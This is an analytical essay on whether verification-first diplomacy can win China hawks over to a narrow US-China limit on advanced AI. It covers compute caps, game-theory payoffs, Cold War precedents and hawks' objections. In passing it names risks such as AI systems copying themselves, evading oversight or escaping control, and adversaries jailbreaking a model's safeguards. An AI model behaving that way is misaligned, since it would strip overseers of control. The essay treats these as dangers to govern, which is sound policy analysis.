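# Verification-first diplomacy and the effort to win China hawks over to AI agreements

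## What verification-first diplomacy proposes, and to whom

Verification-first diplomacy is an approach to international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence. Its advocates want the United States and China to accept a narrow limit on AI development, based on things each government can check without taking the other's word. Their usual model is the nuclear arms control of the Reagan years. They want to persuade China hawks, meaning officials and analysts who treat China mainly as a rival to be outcompeted and expect it to break agreements when it benefits from doing so.

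Verification-first diplomacy addresses an objection that hawks can hold even if they agree that very advanced AI endangers everyone, Americans included. If the United States slows down while China continues in secret, the United States loses its lead and China builds the dangerous system anyway. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for either country only if it has enough confidence that the other is also holding back. The same reasoning applies in Beijing, where officials may suspect American labs of advancing in secret. Some hawks are convinced that China would cheat. In a July 2026 paper, the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, argued that China is interested in AI arms control partly because "Beijing intends to cheat" (NIPP, 2026). The problem has some urgency now that the two governments have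 agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

### Two descriptions of the danger

Americans who worry about AI and China tend to describe the danger in one of two ways, and the two lead to opposite policies.

Some people see China as the main danger. They believe that whoever leads in AI gains an economic and military edge, and they fear that the Chinese Communist Party will get it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the AI company Anthropic, said that advanced chips and the tools for making them are the most important factor within American control that could let the party close the gap. People who hold this view will see slowing down as a loss.

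Others see the technology itself as the danger, so their aim is to slow its development. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, might escape the control of whoever builds it, and then it would matter little which country owned the data centre. Wagman lists outcomes that neither government could want: systems that copy themselves without permission, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight, or help someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

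The verification-first pitch tries to appeal to both camps, as Mark Beall did when he told a U.S. House committee in 2025 that America was in two AI races with China. Beijing has no reason to sign a limit justified only by fear of China, and if the only justification is the danger to humanity, hawks will ask what happens when Beijing signs and then cheats. Advocates therefore present the shared danger as the reason to want a deal and verification as protection against cheating by the other side.

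How good verification has to be depends on which of two standard game theory models, both mentioned in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), better describes the United States and China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race while the other holds back, so it cheats even when it is sure the other is honest. In an assurance game, each would rather that both held back, and it races only because it fears the other will. If losing control of AI would ruin the winner along with everyone else, the two countries are in something like an assurance game, and fairly modest verification might be enough to reassure both. If the winner would come out ahead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and verification has to catch a government that is trying hard to evade it. Hawks generally assume the prisoner's dilemma. That is also the safer assumption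 for anyone designing an agreement, since Washington cannot be sure which game Beijing believes it is in.

### What verification means

Verification is gathering and assessing evidence to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same definition in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long study of which AI agreements states could check.

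Monitoring is only the gathering of evidence, though people often use the word as a synonym for verification. It needs no agreement, so a satellite can photograph a new Chinese data centre whether or not Beijing has promised anything about it. Verification compares that evidence with a promise. Enforcement comes afterwards and is whatever the other party does about a violation, such as imposing sanctions or restarting its own programme. A government relies on trust where its evidence runs out. Verification reduces the need for trust but never quite removes it, because somebody still has to believe that the instruments work and that there is no hidden site.

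Enforcement matters as much as detection. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible, and the realistic aim is to make cheating likely enough to be caught, and punished heavily enough, that compliance is the better bet. Suppose a secret violation brings a gain *G* if it succeeds and a penalty *C* if the other side catches it in time, and that the chance of being caught in time is *p*. Honesty pays when *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. If the gain and the penalty are equal, *p* has to exceed one half. If the gain is ten times the penalty, *p* has to exceed ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent. A hawk who thinks superintelligence would decide the contest permanently is therefore consistent in demanding near-perfect inspection. If nobody would impose the penalty, *C* is zero and inspection does not deter cheating, however good it is.

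A state can gather evidence about another from outside, with satellites and spies, or with the other state's cooperation, if it lets in inspectors or their equipment. Harack and colleagues think outside observation is of limited use for AI. It can show a country's broad activity, such as its investment in computing and power supply, but it cannot reliably show what the computers are doing. Checking compliance with rules about computation therefore requires the inspected government's cooperation.

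That cooperation would nearly always centre on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Inspectors can locate and count chips, whereas the other main ingredients, data and algorithms, are files and ideas that people can copy or carry in their heads. The largest training runs, the computations that produce a model or substantially improve it, use thousands of chips. Compute also suits both camps, because both need to know where the chips are, Chhabra to keep advanced ones out of Chinese hands and a treaty inspector to count them.

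### From Russian proverb to Washington slogan

"Trust, but verify" translates a Russian saying, *doveryai, no proveryai*, which rhymes in the original. Vladimir Dal's nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it, and the phrase seems to have caught on in 1938, when *Pravda* ran an editorial headed "The Bolshevik Style of Work – Trust and Verify". The editorial, published late in the Great Purge, was about how the Communist Party should supervise its own members.

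Reagan got the proverb "trust, but verify" from Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian history who advised him from 1984. By Massie's account, in The World's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase* (2014), she suggested it over lunch just before the October 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik, telling Reagan that an actor could learn it in a minute. Massie may have got it from Dmitri Shagin, a Leningrad dissident whom she had questioned about proverbs. Shagin watched Reagan on television and recognised the words as his own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians*.

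Reagan quoted the proverb "trust, but verify" at the first session in Reykjavik. According to the American record, The White House's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Reykjavik* (1986), he had just warned that verification would be among the hardest subjects, and Gorbachev smiled and said he knew the proverb. Reagan (1987), in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, recited it again when he signed the treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. Gorbachev interrupted, "You repeat that at every meeting," and Reagan answered, "I like it."

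Reagan's phrase also had an audience at home. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times judged that it "went a long way toward placating right-wing conservatives" who had deep reservations about the missile treaty. Advocates of an AI agreement hope to repeat that effect, but the article is weak evidence for it, since it was a light feature about proverbs and named no conservative whom the phrase had placated.

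Later American officials removed the trust from Reagan's phrase. In 2013 Secretary of State John Kerry said that a deal to dispose of Syria's chemical weapons would follow the rule "verify and verify". Pompeo (2020), in *Communist China and the Free World's Future*, a speech given as secretary of state, recalled Reagan's phrase and amended it: "When it comes to the CCP, I say we must distrust and verify." Pompeo was calling for pressure on Beijing, not proposing an arms treaty, and he used the line to argue for judging Chinese leaders by their behavior and ignoring their promises. The speech did leave some room for bargains on strict terms, since he went on to praise that year's trade deal with China. The AI slogan "verify, don't trust" is close to Pompeo's wording, but it shares Reagan's purpose of making an agreement with an adversary acceptable.

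Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also cites Reagan's "trust, but verify" in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, as the principle that let Cold War arms control go ahead without waiting for trust.

### Three claims in one slogan

A phrase this popular commits nobody to very much. In 2015 American politicians quoted it both for and against the proposed nuclear deal with Iran. The AI version has the same looseness. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, has said that the United States will need either a treaty with China that is "enforceable and verifiable" or a campaign of hostile action short of open war, as NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* recounts. Harris also calls making such a treaty verifiable "very hard". Should diplomats then start talking, or wait until engineers have solved the hard part? The slogan is compatible with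 at least three claims:

- **(a)** Promise only what the other side can check.
- **(b)** Do not negotiate until the other side can check it.
- **(c)** Build the means of checking now, alongside talks.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs. It sets the cap as a number of arithmetic operations and relies on keeping track of chips and verifying how operators use them.

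Someone who holds (a) starts by editing the text. They would replace "Neither side shall build dangerous AI" with a ceiling on operations, because no inspector could say what would count as a breach of the original wording. A thousand chips that each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second cannot do more than about 9 × 10²⁴ in a hundred days, so inspectors who know the number of chips, their speed and the time available can work out the largest training run a site could have completed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats turning a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check as a task in its own right. The same proposal would also stop research that advances toward superintelligence. But if no evidence could reveal a forbidden idea worked out on a whiteboard, (a) requires leaving that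 part of the ban out, however much it matters.

Someone who holds (b) has nothing to edit yet, because negotiations have not begun. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Read strictly, (b) would delay talks on a training cap until about 2030. Even that date assumes that somebody makes the effort, and governments have less reason to fund it if they are not talking. However, the forecast rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost, so states might be able to verify a cruder cap sooner.

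Under (c), diplomats open talks on the cap while engineers build and test the equipment it would need. Much recent activity fits this description. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Amodo, the engineering firm that published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is building a pilot system that re-runs recorded work from a rack of chips to check what the chips did. Dong's advice also fits (c). Dong considers the logic of rebuilding trust before cooperating sound, but thinks the order should be reversed.

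Baker adds a historical argument for (c). All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. For AI, Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments can close quickly once they have the will. A first step toward a training cap might be for countries simply to exchange lists of their largest data centres. The lists would not catch a determined cheat, but inspectors could compare them with the satellite pictures.

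Critics of verification-first diplomacy worry that it makes cooperation wait for tools that are not ready. This objection applies fully to (b), which prescribes waiting. It applies only partly to (a), under which negotiators can begin at once and governments can sign whatever is already checkable. Harack and colleagues think that includes agreements to pool resources for a common AI project. But (a) delays or excludes any promise that nobody can yet check, which for now may include the training cap itself. The objection applies least to (c), under which the talks and the engineering start together. The remaining risk with (c) is that a government with no interest in a deal could fund pilot projects year after year and describe them as progress.

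## The case for leading with verification

Mark Beall's testimony to Congress is the closest thing to a standard statement of the verification-first case. Beall was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. On 25 June 2025 he testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, an audience not inclined to favor talks with Beijing.

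### Beall's two races

In written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Beall described two races. The first is the familiar contest for an economic, military and geopolitical edge, which he wanted America to win. The second is a race toward superintelligence, which, he wrote, "cannot be won – only survived".

Beall grouped his advice under protect, promote and prepare. Protecting meant keeping American technology from the Chinese military. Promoting meant deregulation, faster construction, and getting American AI to allies before they had to choose Beijing's. A hawk could agree to both without conceding anything. Beall raised cooperation with China only under preparing, and did so cautiously: "If we can implement appropriate verification measures, then maybe there could be a deal."

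Beall was even more cautious in his spoken testimony. According to the transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he recommended a narrow dialogue with China only if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. He had written that Washington should already be open to talks, with verification as the condition for a deal. But when he spoke, he said Washington would have to "figure out appropriate verification measures" before there was even "room for a discussion" of limits, which comes close to refusing to negotiate until verification tools exist. He was probably shortening his text to fit a few minutes rather than changing his mind, but a diplomat would take opposite instructions from the two versions.

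Beall also asked Congress for a classified programme to test AI models for their potential as weapons and for the risk of humans losing control of them. Congress could set that up without asking Beijing for anything.

Eleven months later Beall made the case again but left verification out. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall as Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, he proposed a "competition floor". Above the floor, the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on the risks of AI being used as a weapon or running out of control. Beall admitted that Chinese companies cheat and steal chips, but he thought a deal could hold because a rogue system from either country threatens both, and because Trump had leverage. The Chinese advisers and laboratory directors he had met first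 complained about export controls, then asked to talk about managing risk.

Verification probably dropped out because Beall was asking for so little. He wanted one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and an official on each side with the authority to work out the rest, neither of which requires inspection. But the question of verification comes back as soon as those officials draft a limit, because Washington can share a danger with China and still not know whether a Chinese data centre is keeping to the limit.

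Beall's evidence of leverage is also thinner than he made it sound. Complaints about export controls don't show that the controls are crippling, because people complain about merely annoying ones too. One exchange he reported also poses a problem for the Cold War model. When he remarked to a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." An invitation to repeat the arms control of the Reagan years may therefore appeal less to Beijing than to Washington.

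### Harris and the price of caution

Jeremie Harris came to the idea of a treaty through different reasoning. As NonZero recounted in July 2026, he started from Washington's decision to hold back two new models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while officials assessed them. Kurenkov (2026), who hosts a podcast with Harris, noted that OpenAI could at first offer its model to only about 20 approved organisations.

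Harris disliked the way Trump used this power but thought the caution itself reasonable. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and Fable is a version of it with safeguards that make it refuse certain requests. Users have often found ways around such safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and Harris called it "100 percent guaranteed" that China and other adversaries would jailbreak Mythos after its release. Delay therefore makes sense, but if Washington makes it routine, American companies lose money and time, and China can use the time to catch up. Anyone who wants the caution has to stop China from exploiting it, which Harris thought required either a verified treaty or a campaign, which he also called "sub-threshold warfare", to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI.

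Harris argued by elimination that anyone who rejects verification will end up with something worse, without claiming that verification was achievable. The argument fails for a hawk who thinks covert disruption would work and stay contained, or who would drop the caution and release the models.

Harris also worried about a different danger than Beall did. Beall worried most about a system that nobody controls, while Harris, at least in the near term, worried about cyberweapons in the hands of states, above all China. If Chinese hackers get a jailbroken Mythos, America loses and China gains, so the two countries share that danger only in that each fears the other. A treaty against such cyberweapons would have to work in something like a prisoner's dilemma, which may be partly why Harris calls verification "very hard".

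Robert Wright, who wrote the NonZero article, thinks the argument matters because of who made it. Jeremie Harris does have hawkish credentials. In The Trajectory's *What Makes US-China Alignment Around AGI So Hard*, an interview about artificial general intelligence, he and Edouard Harris warned against trusting China, described espionage in Western laboratories, and argued that slowing China's progress might be vital. They also discussed tamper-proof chips as a verification tool. However, Beall and both Harrises co-founded Gladstone AI, so it would be a mistake to count Beall and Jeremie Harris as two hawks who reached the idea of a verified treaty independently.

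### Inspection or threats?

Several articles in outlets with conservative readers have urged Trump to make an AI deal with Xi. They differ on what would make China keep the deal.

Salvador (2026) wrote *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He granted that China has not been a trusted competitor, but argued that "technical means of verification" would let Washington hold it to an agreement "without blind trust". He did not name any of those means. This is a gap because the deal he described would keep powerful models away from terrorists, and someone can leak a copy of a model without moving any chips.

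Mike Lyons, a combat veteran and media commentator, also called for verification in RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), though he was writing about military AI, not superintelligence. He wrote that sceptics who say nobody can trust Beijing "are right", but cited SALT, the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s, as a precedent for negotiating without trust. Lyons wanted Xi to promise in writing that humans will keep the final say over nuclear weapons, and wanted both sides to verify this as rigorously as warheads were once counted. That promise would be harder to check than the SALT limits on missile launchers, which satellites could photograph, because no satellite can show whether a general or a program made a decision.

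Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, put more weight on threats. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), he borrowed Beall's two races and proposed that nobody build superintelligence. Washington would find offending data centres by their enormous power consumption and by location trackers on AI chips, and could then threaten them with cyberattacks. This plan needs some monitoring but not Chinese consent to inspections. However, power consumption and chip locations don't show what a data centre is computing, so Washington might threaten sites that had broken no rule.

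Patrick Dugan, another independent researcher, argued in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here’s How* that Trump should negotiate from strength and offer the Chinese Communist Party the stability it prizes. The package would include a jointly funded task force against rogue AI and a safety pledge covering AI that improves itself, but no scheme for verification.

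The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* was a similar appeal, timed for Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The summit fell far short of a treaty. According to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), it ended with a two-month extension of the trade truce and "warm words".

These articles are good evidence of how advocates talk to conservatives but poor evidence of what hawks think. Hausenloy even told Trump to dismiss the hawks' objections. Salvador cited a poll in which 77 per cent of Americans supported, and 9 per cent opposed, a deal with China to stop terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the question mentioned terrorists and left out the possibility that China would cheat, so the result cannot show whether verification wins anyone over.

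A deal could use both inspection and threats, since inspection reassures Washington that Beijing is complying and a threat gives Beijing a reason to sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Verification-first advocates who reject this method still have to explain why Beijing would sign.

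### The argument by premises

Put together from Beall, Harris and the op-eds that rely on checking, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Hawks reject agreements with China mainly because they expect China to cheat.
2. Good enough checking can take the place of trust.
3. A limit on superintelligence alone leaves the United States free to compete with China commercially and militarily.
4. If anyone loses control of a superintelligent system, both countries lose.

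A hawk who accepts all this should accept a narrow limit that each side can check.

Some hawks do object that China would cheat, but that is rarely their only objection. NIPP, which predicted that Beijing would cheat, also argued that China is interested in AI arms control because it is behind in several critical areas. If so, a slowdown would help China even if it kept every promise, and verification could not change that.

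Verification without enforcement deters nobody, so Harris asked for a treaty that was both verifiable and enforceable. Wagman also wants "enforceable brakes" along with shared warning signs. Inspection may also expose secrets, and a government could refuse it for that reason alone.

The narrowness of the limit is harder to defend than it looks, because the same companies run both of Beall's races, largely on the same chips. In Townhall, Beall treated Mythos both as a national security capability, which would put it above the floor, and as proof of the weaponisation risk that belongs below it. That leaves unclear whether America should build the next Mythos as fast as it can or coordinate with Beijing about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would preserve access to current, safe applications while halting dangerous advances in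 capability. Under its training cap, a company could go on selling today's models but might not be allowed to train a much larger successor, which many hawks would call a limit on the first race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply to this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They agree that controls on AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart and both countries will use AI everywhere. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out, since it would need the very largest data centres, and that each country could keep it separate from the computers its military uses every day. They concede that this difference could disappear if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. So a limit can be narrow while superintelligence takes an exceptionally large project, but it has to broaden as the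 required scale falls.

The other three claims only address objections to a limit, so without a shared danger they give a hawk no reason to want one.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman offer the fullest argument that the danger is shared. They accept two premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They then ask what a race would be like if both were true.

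They argue that a race would be very dangerous even for the leader. A rival that saw it was about to lose would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A race would also leave little time to work on control, and a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. Even a perfectly obedient system would let the few people in charge of it overpower the rest of their country, so an American victory might end American democracy.

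If all that is right, each country would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it doubts the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game. Dugan made a similar claim about China's leaders, writing that they do not want superintelligence but "fear they need it to compete". He inferred this mostly from the party's ideology, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one.

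*The Manhattan Trap* gives each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the paper's table has those last two figures swapped, but its argument works only with the values given here.) Let *p* be a country's confidence that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these figures, even a hawk who is 85 per cent sure that China will cheat should agree to restraint.

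No hawk will accept that, because Katzke and Futerman score losing to China by holding back alone at 0 and a race between the two countries at 1, which makes losing only slightly worse. Suppose a hawk scores losing at −100 and leaves the other payoffs as they are. The game is still a trust dilemma, since each country still does best when both hold back, but the hawk now needs to be about 93 per cent confident that China will hold back. Katzke and Futerman are right that the required confidence is always less than certainty and falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable, but whether modest inspection is enough depends on how bad it would be to come second.

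They also give an example that better shows what inspection is for. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that wants only to survive will build. If inspection cut the 20 per cent to 5, the same government would hold back, even though the technology would be no safer.

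Inspection would let each country see whether the other was racing, and each would know that its own cheating would be visible too. It would not change what either country wants, and each would still race if it saw the other racing. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology, partly because they think satellites could spot the construction of the huge data centres involved.

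### How much checking a hawk would need

A rough formula shows which disagreements better verification can settle. The numbers below are an invented illustration and do not come from any government or study. Suppose that a government accepts a deal if

*G* ≥ (1 − *d*)*qL*

Here *G* is what the government gains if both sides hold back, compared with having no deal. The chance it gives to the other side cheating is *q*, and *L* is its loss if it fails to catch the cheating in time. The chance that it does catch it in time is *d*. (The earlier inequality about whether honesty pays used *G* for the cheat's gain. This one is about the government that fears being cheated.)

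A hawk for whom *G* is 3 and *L* is 10 might put the chance of Chinese cheating at 0.9. With no checking, the expected loss is 9, three times the gain, so the hawk refuses. Checking has to remove two thirds of that loss, so the hawk accepts once *d* reaches about 0.67. A colleague who agrees about everything else but puts the chance of cheating at 0.2 expects to lose only 2, and would sign without any inspection. They disagree only about how likely China is to cheat. The pitch is designed for this disagreement, since better verification can get both of them to sign.

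The formula is crude and can put the required *d* too low or too high. It includes the whole gain from mutual restraint, even though this hawk expects restraint to be mutual only one time in ten. If the gain counts only when China complies, the hawk needs *d* to be about 0.97. The formula also leaves out deterrence, since a government that expects to get caught may decide not to cheat. Suppose the hawk thinks an even chance of detection would cut the likelihood of cheating from 0.9 to 0.6. In the original formula, the expected loss then falls to 3 and the hawk accepts at *d* = 0.5. The *d* that hawks require therefore depends heavily on whether they believe Beijing can be deterred or assume that it cheats regardless.

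Now set *G* to zero. Even perfect detection only brings the hawk to the point of indifference. If *G* is negative, no amount of detection makes the deal attractive. This is the position of someone who thinks that America is winning, that its laboratories can control what they build, and that an honest pause would throw away the lead. It is also the position of anyone who means what Senator Ted Cruz reportedly told people who worry about runaway AI. By Hausenloy's account in RealClearWire, Cruz would rather die and become American paperclips than Chinese ones. (A machine that turns everything, people included, into paperclips is a stock example of AI out of control.)

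Harris's argument also bears on *G*. He compares a treaty with covert conflict, and a hawk who dreads that conflict has more to gain from a deal than one who thinks the alternative is a race that America wins comfortably. Threats like those Salib and Hausenloy recommend also give Beijing more to gain from a deal, by making the absence of one worse.

The pitch can therefore work only on hawks who already see a danger to both countries but hold back from an agreement because they expect China to cheat. Beall and Harris both fit that description reasonably well. Wright expects others to follow as they learn more about the technology's risks. If he is right, evidence of the danger will persuade them, and verification will be useful only afterwards. The classified testing programme that Beall requested might supply some of that evidence by showing members of Congress how American models behave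 when someone tries to make them slip out of control.

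## Why many China hawks still refuse

The verification-first pitch suits hawks who want a limit on AI but expect China to cheat. Many hawks don't want a limit, or don't want one yet, including some who have worked on arms control. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and then led AI policy toward China on Joe Biden's National Security Council. Distrust of Beijing also crosses party lines. In May 2026 Semafor quoted the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal doubting that China is a trustworthy partner for AI talks, while the Republican James Lankford supported the talks.

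Hawks give four kinds of reason for refusing:

1. China would cheat, and nobody would catch it in time.
2. Nobody can define the activity that the agreement is supposed to limit.
3. America is ahead and should stay ahead.
4. Washington will get better terms if it waits.

Better verification could address the fear of undetected cheating. It can check compliance with a well-defined limit, but the limit has to be defined first. It does almost nothing to persuade hawks who want to keep the lead or wait for more leverage. Most hawks give several of these reasons, so it is easy to misjudge which one matters most to them.

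### China would cheat unseen

The National Institute for Public Policy's prediction that Beijing would cheat comes from *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article by Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect American companies to more or less obey a treaty because the rule of law backs treaties in America, but they expect Communist Party members to make sure that nobody in China obeys. They think Beijing already treats trade agreements this way, using them to enter foreign markets while shielding its own.

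This is a better argument than the general complaint that China is untrustworthy. An American company that secretly broke a cap on training runs would have to worry about prosecutors, reporters and its own staff. A Chinese company that broke the cap on the party's orders would have much less to fear from any of them. Identical inspections in both countries would therefore leave Washington less sure of China than Beijing was of America. (Beijing might disagree, since the US government has run secret programmes of its own.)

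Inspection could in principle answer this argument by doing in China some of what courts and newspapers do in America. Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, and McGuire thinks China would probably break an agreement that nobody could verify. Both judgements depend on the state of verification technology, so better technology could overturn them.

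Since September 2026, hawks have also been able to cite an official accusation of bad faith. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. According to the agencies, the companies made millions of requests through many providers. They also used a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, to get around regional restrictions and make the requests hard to trace.

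China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, quoted a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that American developers use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July it had already claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

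The two governments agree on more than their language suggests. The American agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique, and Chinese researchers openly describe using it. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found, for example, that a Shanghai team had used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to help retrain an Alibaba model. An earlier Reuters review, published as AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had also used outputs from American models.

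The dispute is mostly about how much distillation took place and how much it mattered. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The agencies' account lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. This may only be careless drafting, but it makes the account less credible when readers are expected to take its evidence on trust.

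Even if all the accusations are true, they do not show that China breaks agreements it has signed. The companies are accused of violating other companies' terms of use, and Beijing had not promised to stop them. When American officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. But if Chinese companies can hide an operation of this size behind intermediaries, inspectors should not rely on what they can see from outside.

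A closer precedent is the mid-2010s agreement in which the United States and China promised to stop hacking each other. In *AI Safety*, a set of short comments by fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little from the September 2026 summit. Elly Rostoum wrote that if the hacking deal ever had any teeth, they were "pretty much gone now". But neither government could inspect the other's hackers, so the deal's failure is a reason to avoid promises that nobody can check, as verification-first advocates also recommend.

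Better detection would not have helped in some of the historical cases that hawks cite. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Versailles Treaty knew Germany was violating it but lacked the will to respond. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offers two further warnings in *AI Dialogue with China*. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Japan, by contrast, withdrew openly from the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around its limits.

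Verification might have exposed the Soviet programme, since the convention had no inspection system. It would not have helped in Japan's case, where the danger was that the other countries could not rebuild fast enough. A country that accepts a limit on AI would need to keep the staff, chips and plans to restart. One proposal in War on the Rocks would have the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one. That would remove one excuse for delay, though a government could still be too afraid to act.

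### There is nothing to count

Nuclear inspectors could count missiles, but Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI leaves inspectors with nothing comparable to "count and cap", because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the middle section of their article, which contains this argument, and that they edited it. R Street similarly argues that AI has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what the model can do.

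These points are nearly decisive against a treaty that permits some uses of a model and forbids others, but they are weaker against a cap on training. An inspector checking how many operations a data centre could have performed doesn't need to count the resulting model's parameters or know whether it will write briefs or phishing emails.

Dodge and Hochberg also reject this, listing computing time among the things that are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet the strict export controls they recommend on chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access would put a ceiling on China's computing power. The controls would cover even chips no longer in American possession. To enforce these controls, officials would have to track the chips much as a treaty inspector would.

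Hawks could reply that a treaty, unlike export controls, can't tolerate leaks. If smugglers get a tenth of the restricted chips through, China still has far less computing power than it wanted, but a tenth of a country's chips hidden from inspectors might be enough for a forbidden training run. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement leaks, citing the three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. So their recommendation undercuts the claim that computing power can't be counted, but it doesn't prove that compliance with a treaty can be checked.

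In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre agree that a total ban on military AI is unworkable, but think states could prohibit particular applications if the ban was clear and they could verify it. They suggest intrusive inspections, restrictions on computing infrastructure, and limits on physical features that outsiders can observe, such as a system's size or weight. States therefore have to define what is banned before they can inspect for it. Better instruments would give them more definitions to choose from, but adding inspectors would not make a vague ban clearer.

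Distillation is a problem for a definition based on computing power. A cap assumes that dangerous abilities require a large training run, but a developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers can get some of those abilities with less computing power. Reuters reported that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that developers still need advanced computing power. They also need a model to copy, so if neither country trains a model above the cap, neither can distil abilities beyond it from the other's models. The danger is greatest if somebody builds such a model in secret or had one before the treaty began. Negotiators would also have to lower the cap as training methods improved, and they could not learn from inspections how far to lower it.

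### America should stay ahead

Some hawks would object to a limit even if they knew China would obey it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side of the AI talks, expressed the underlying fear in September 2026 when he said "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Chen and Li quoted the remark as a sign of American anxiety.

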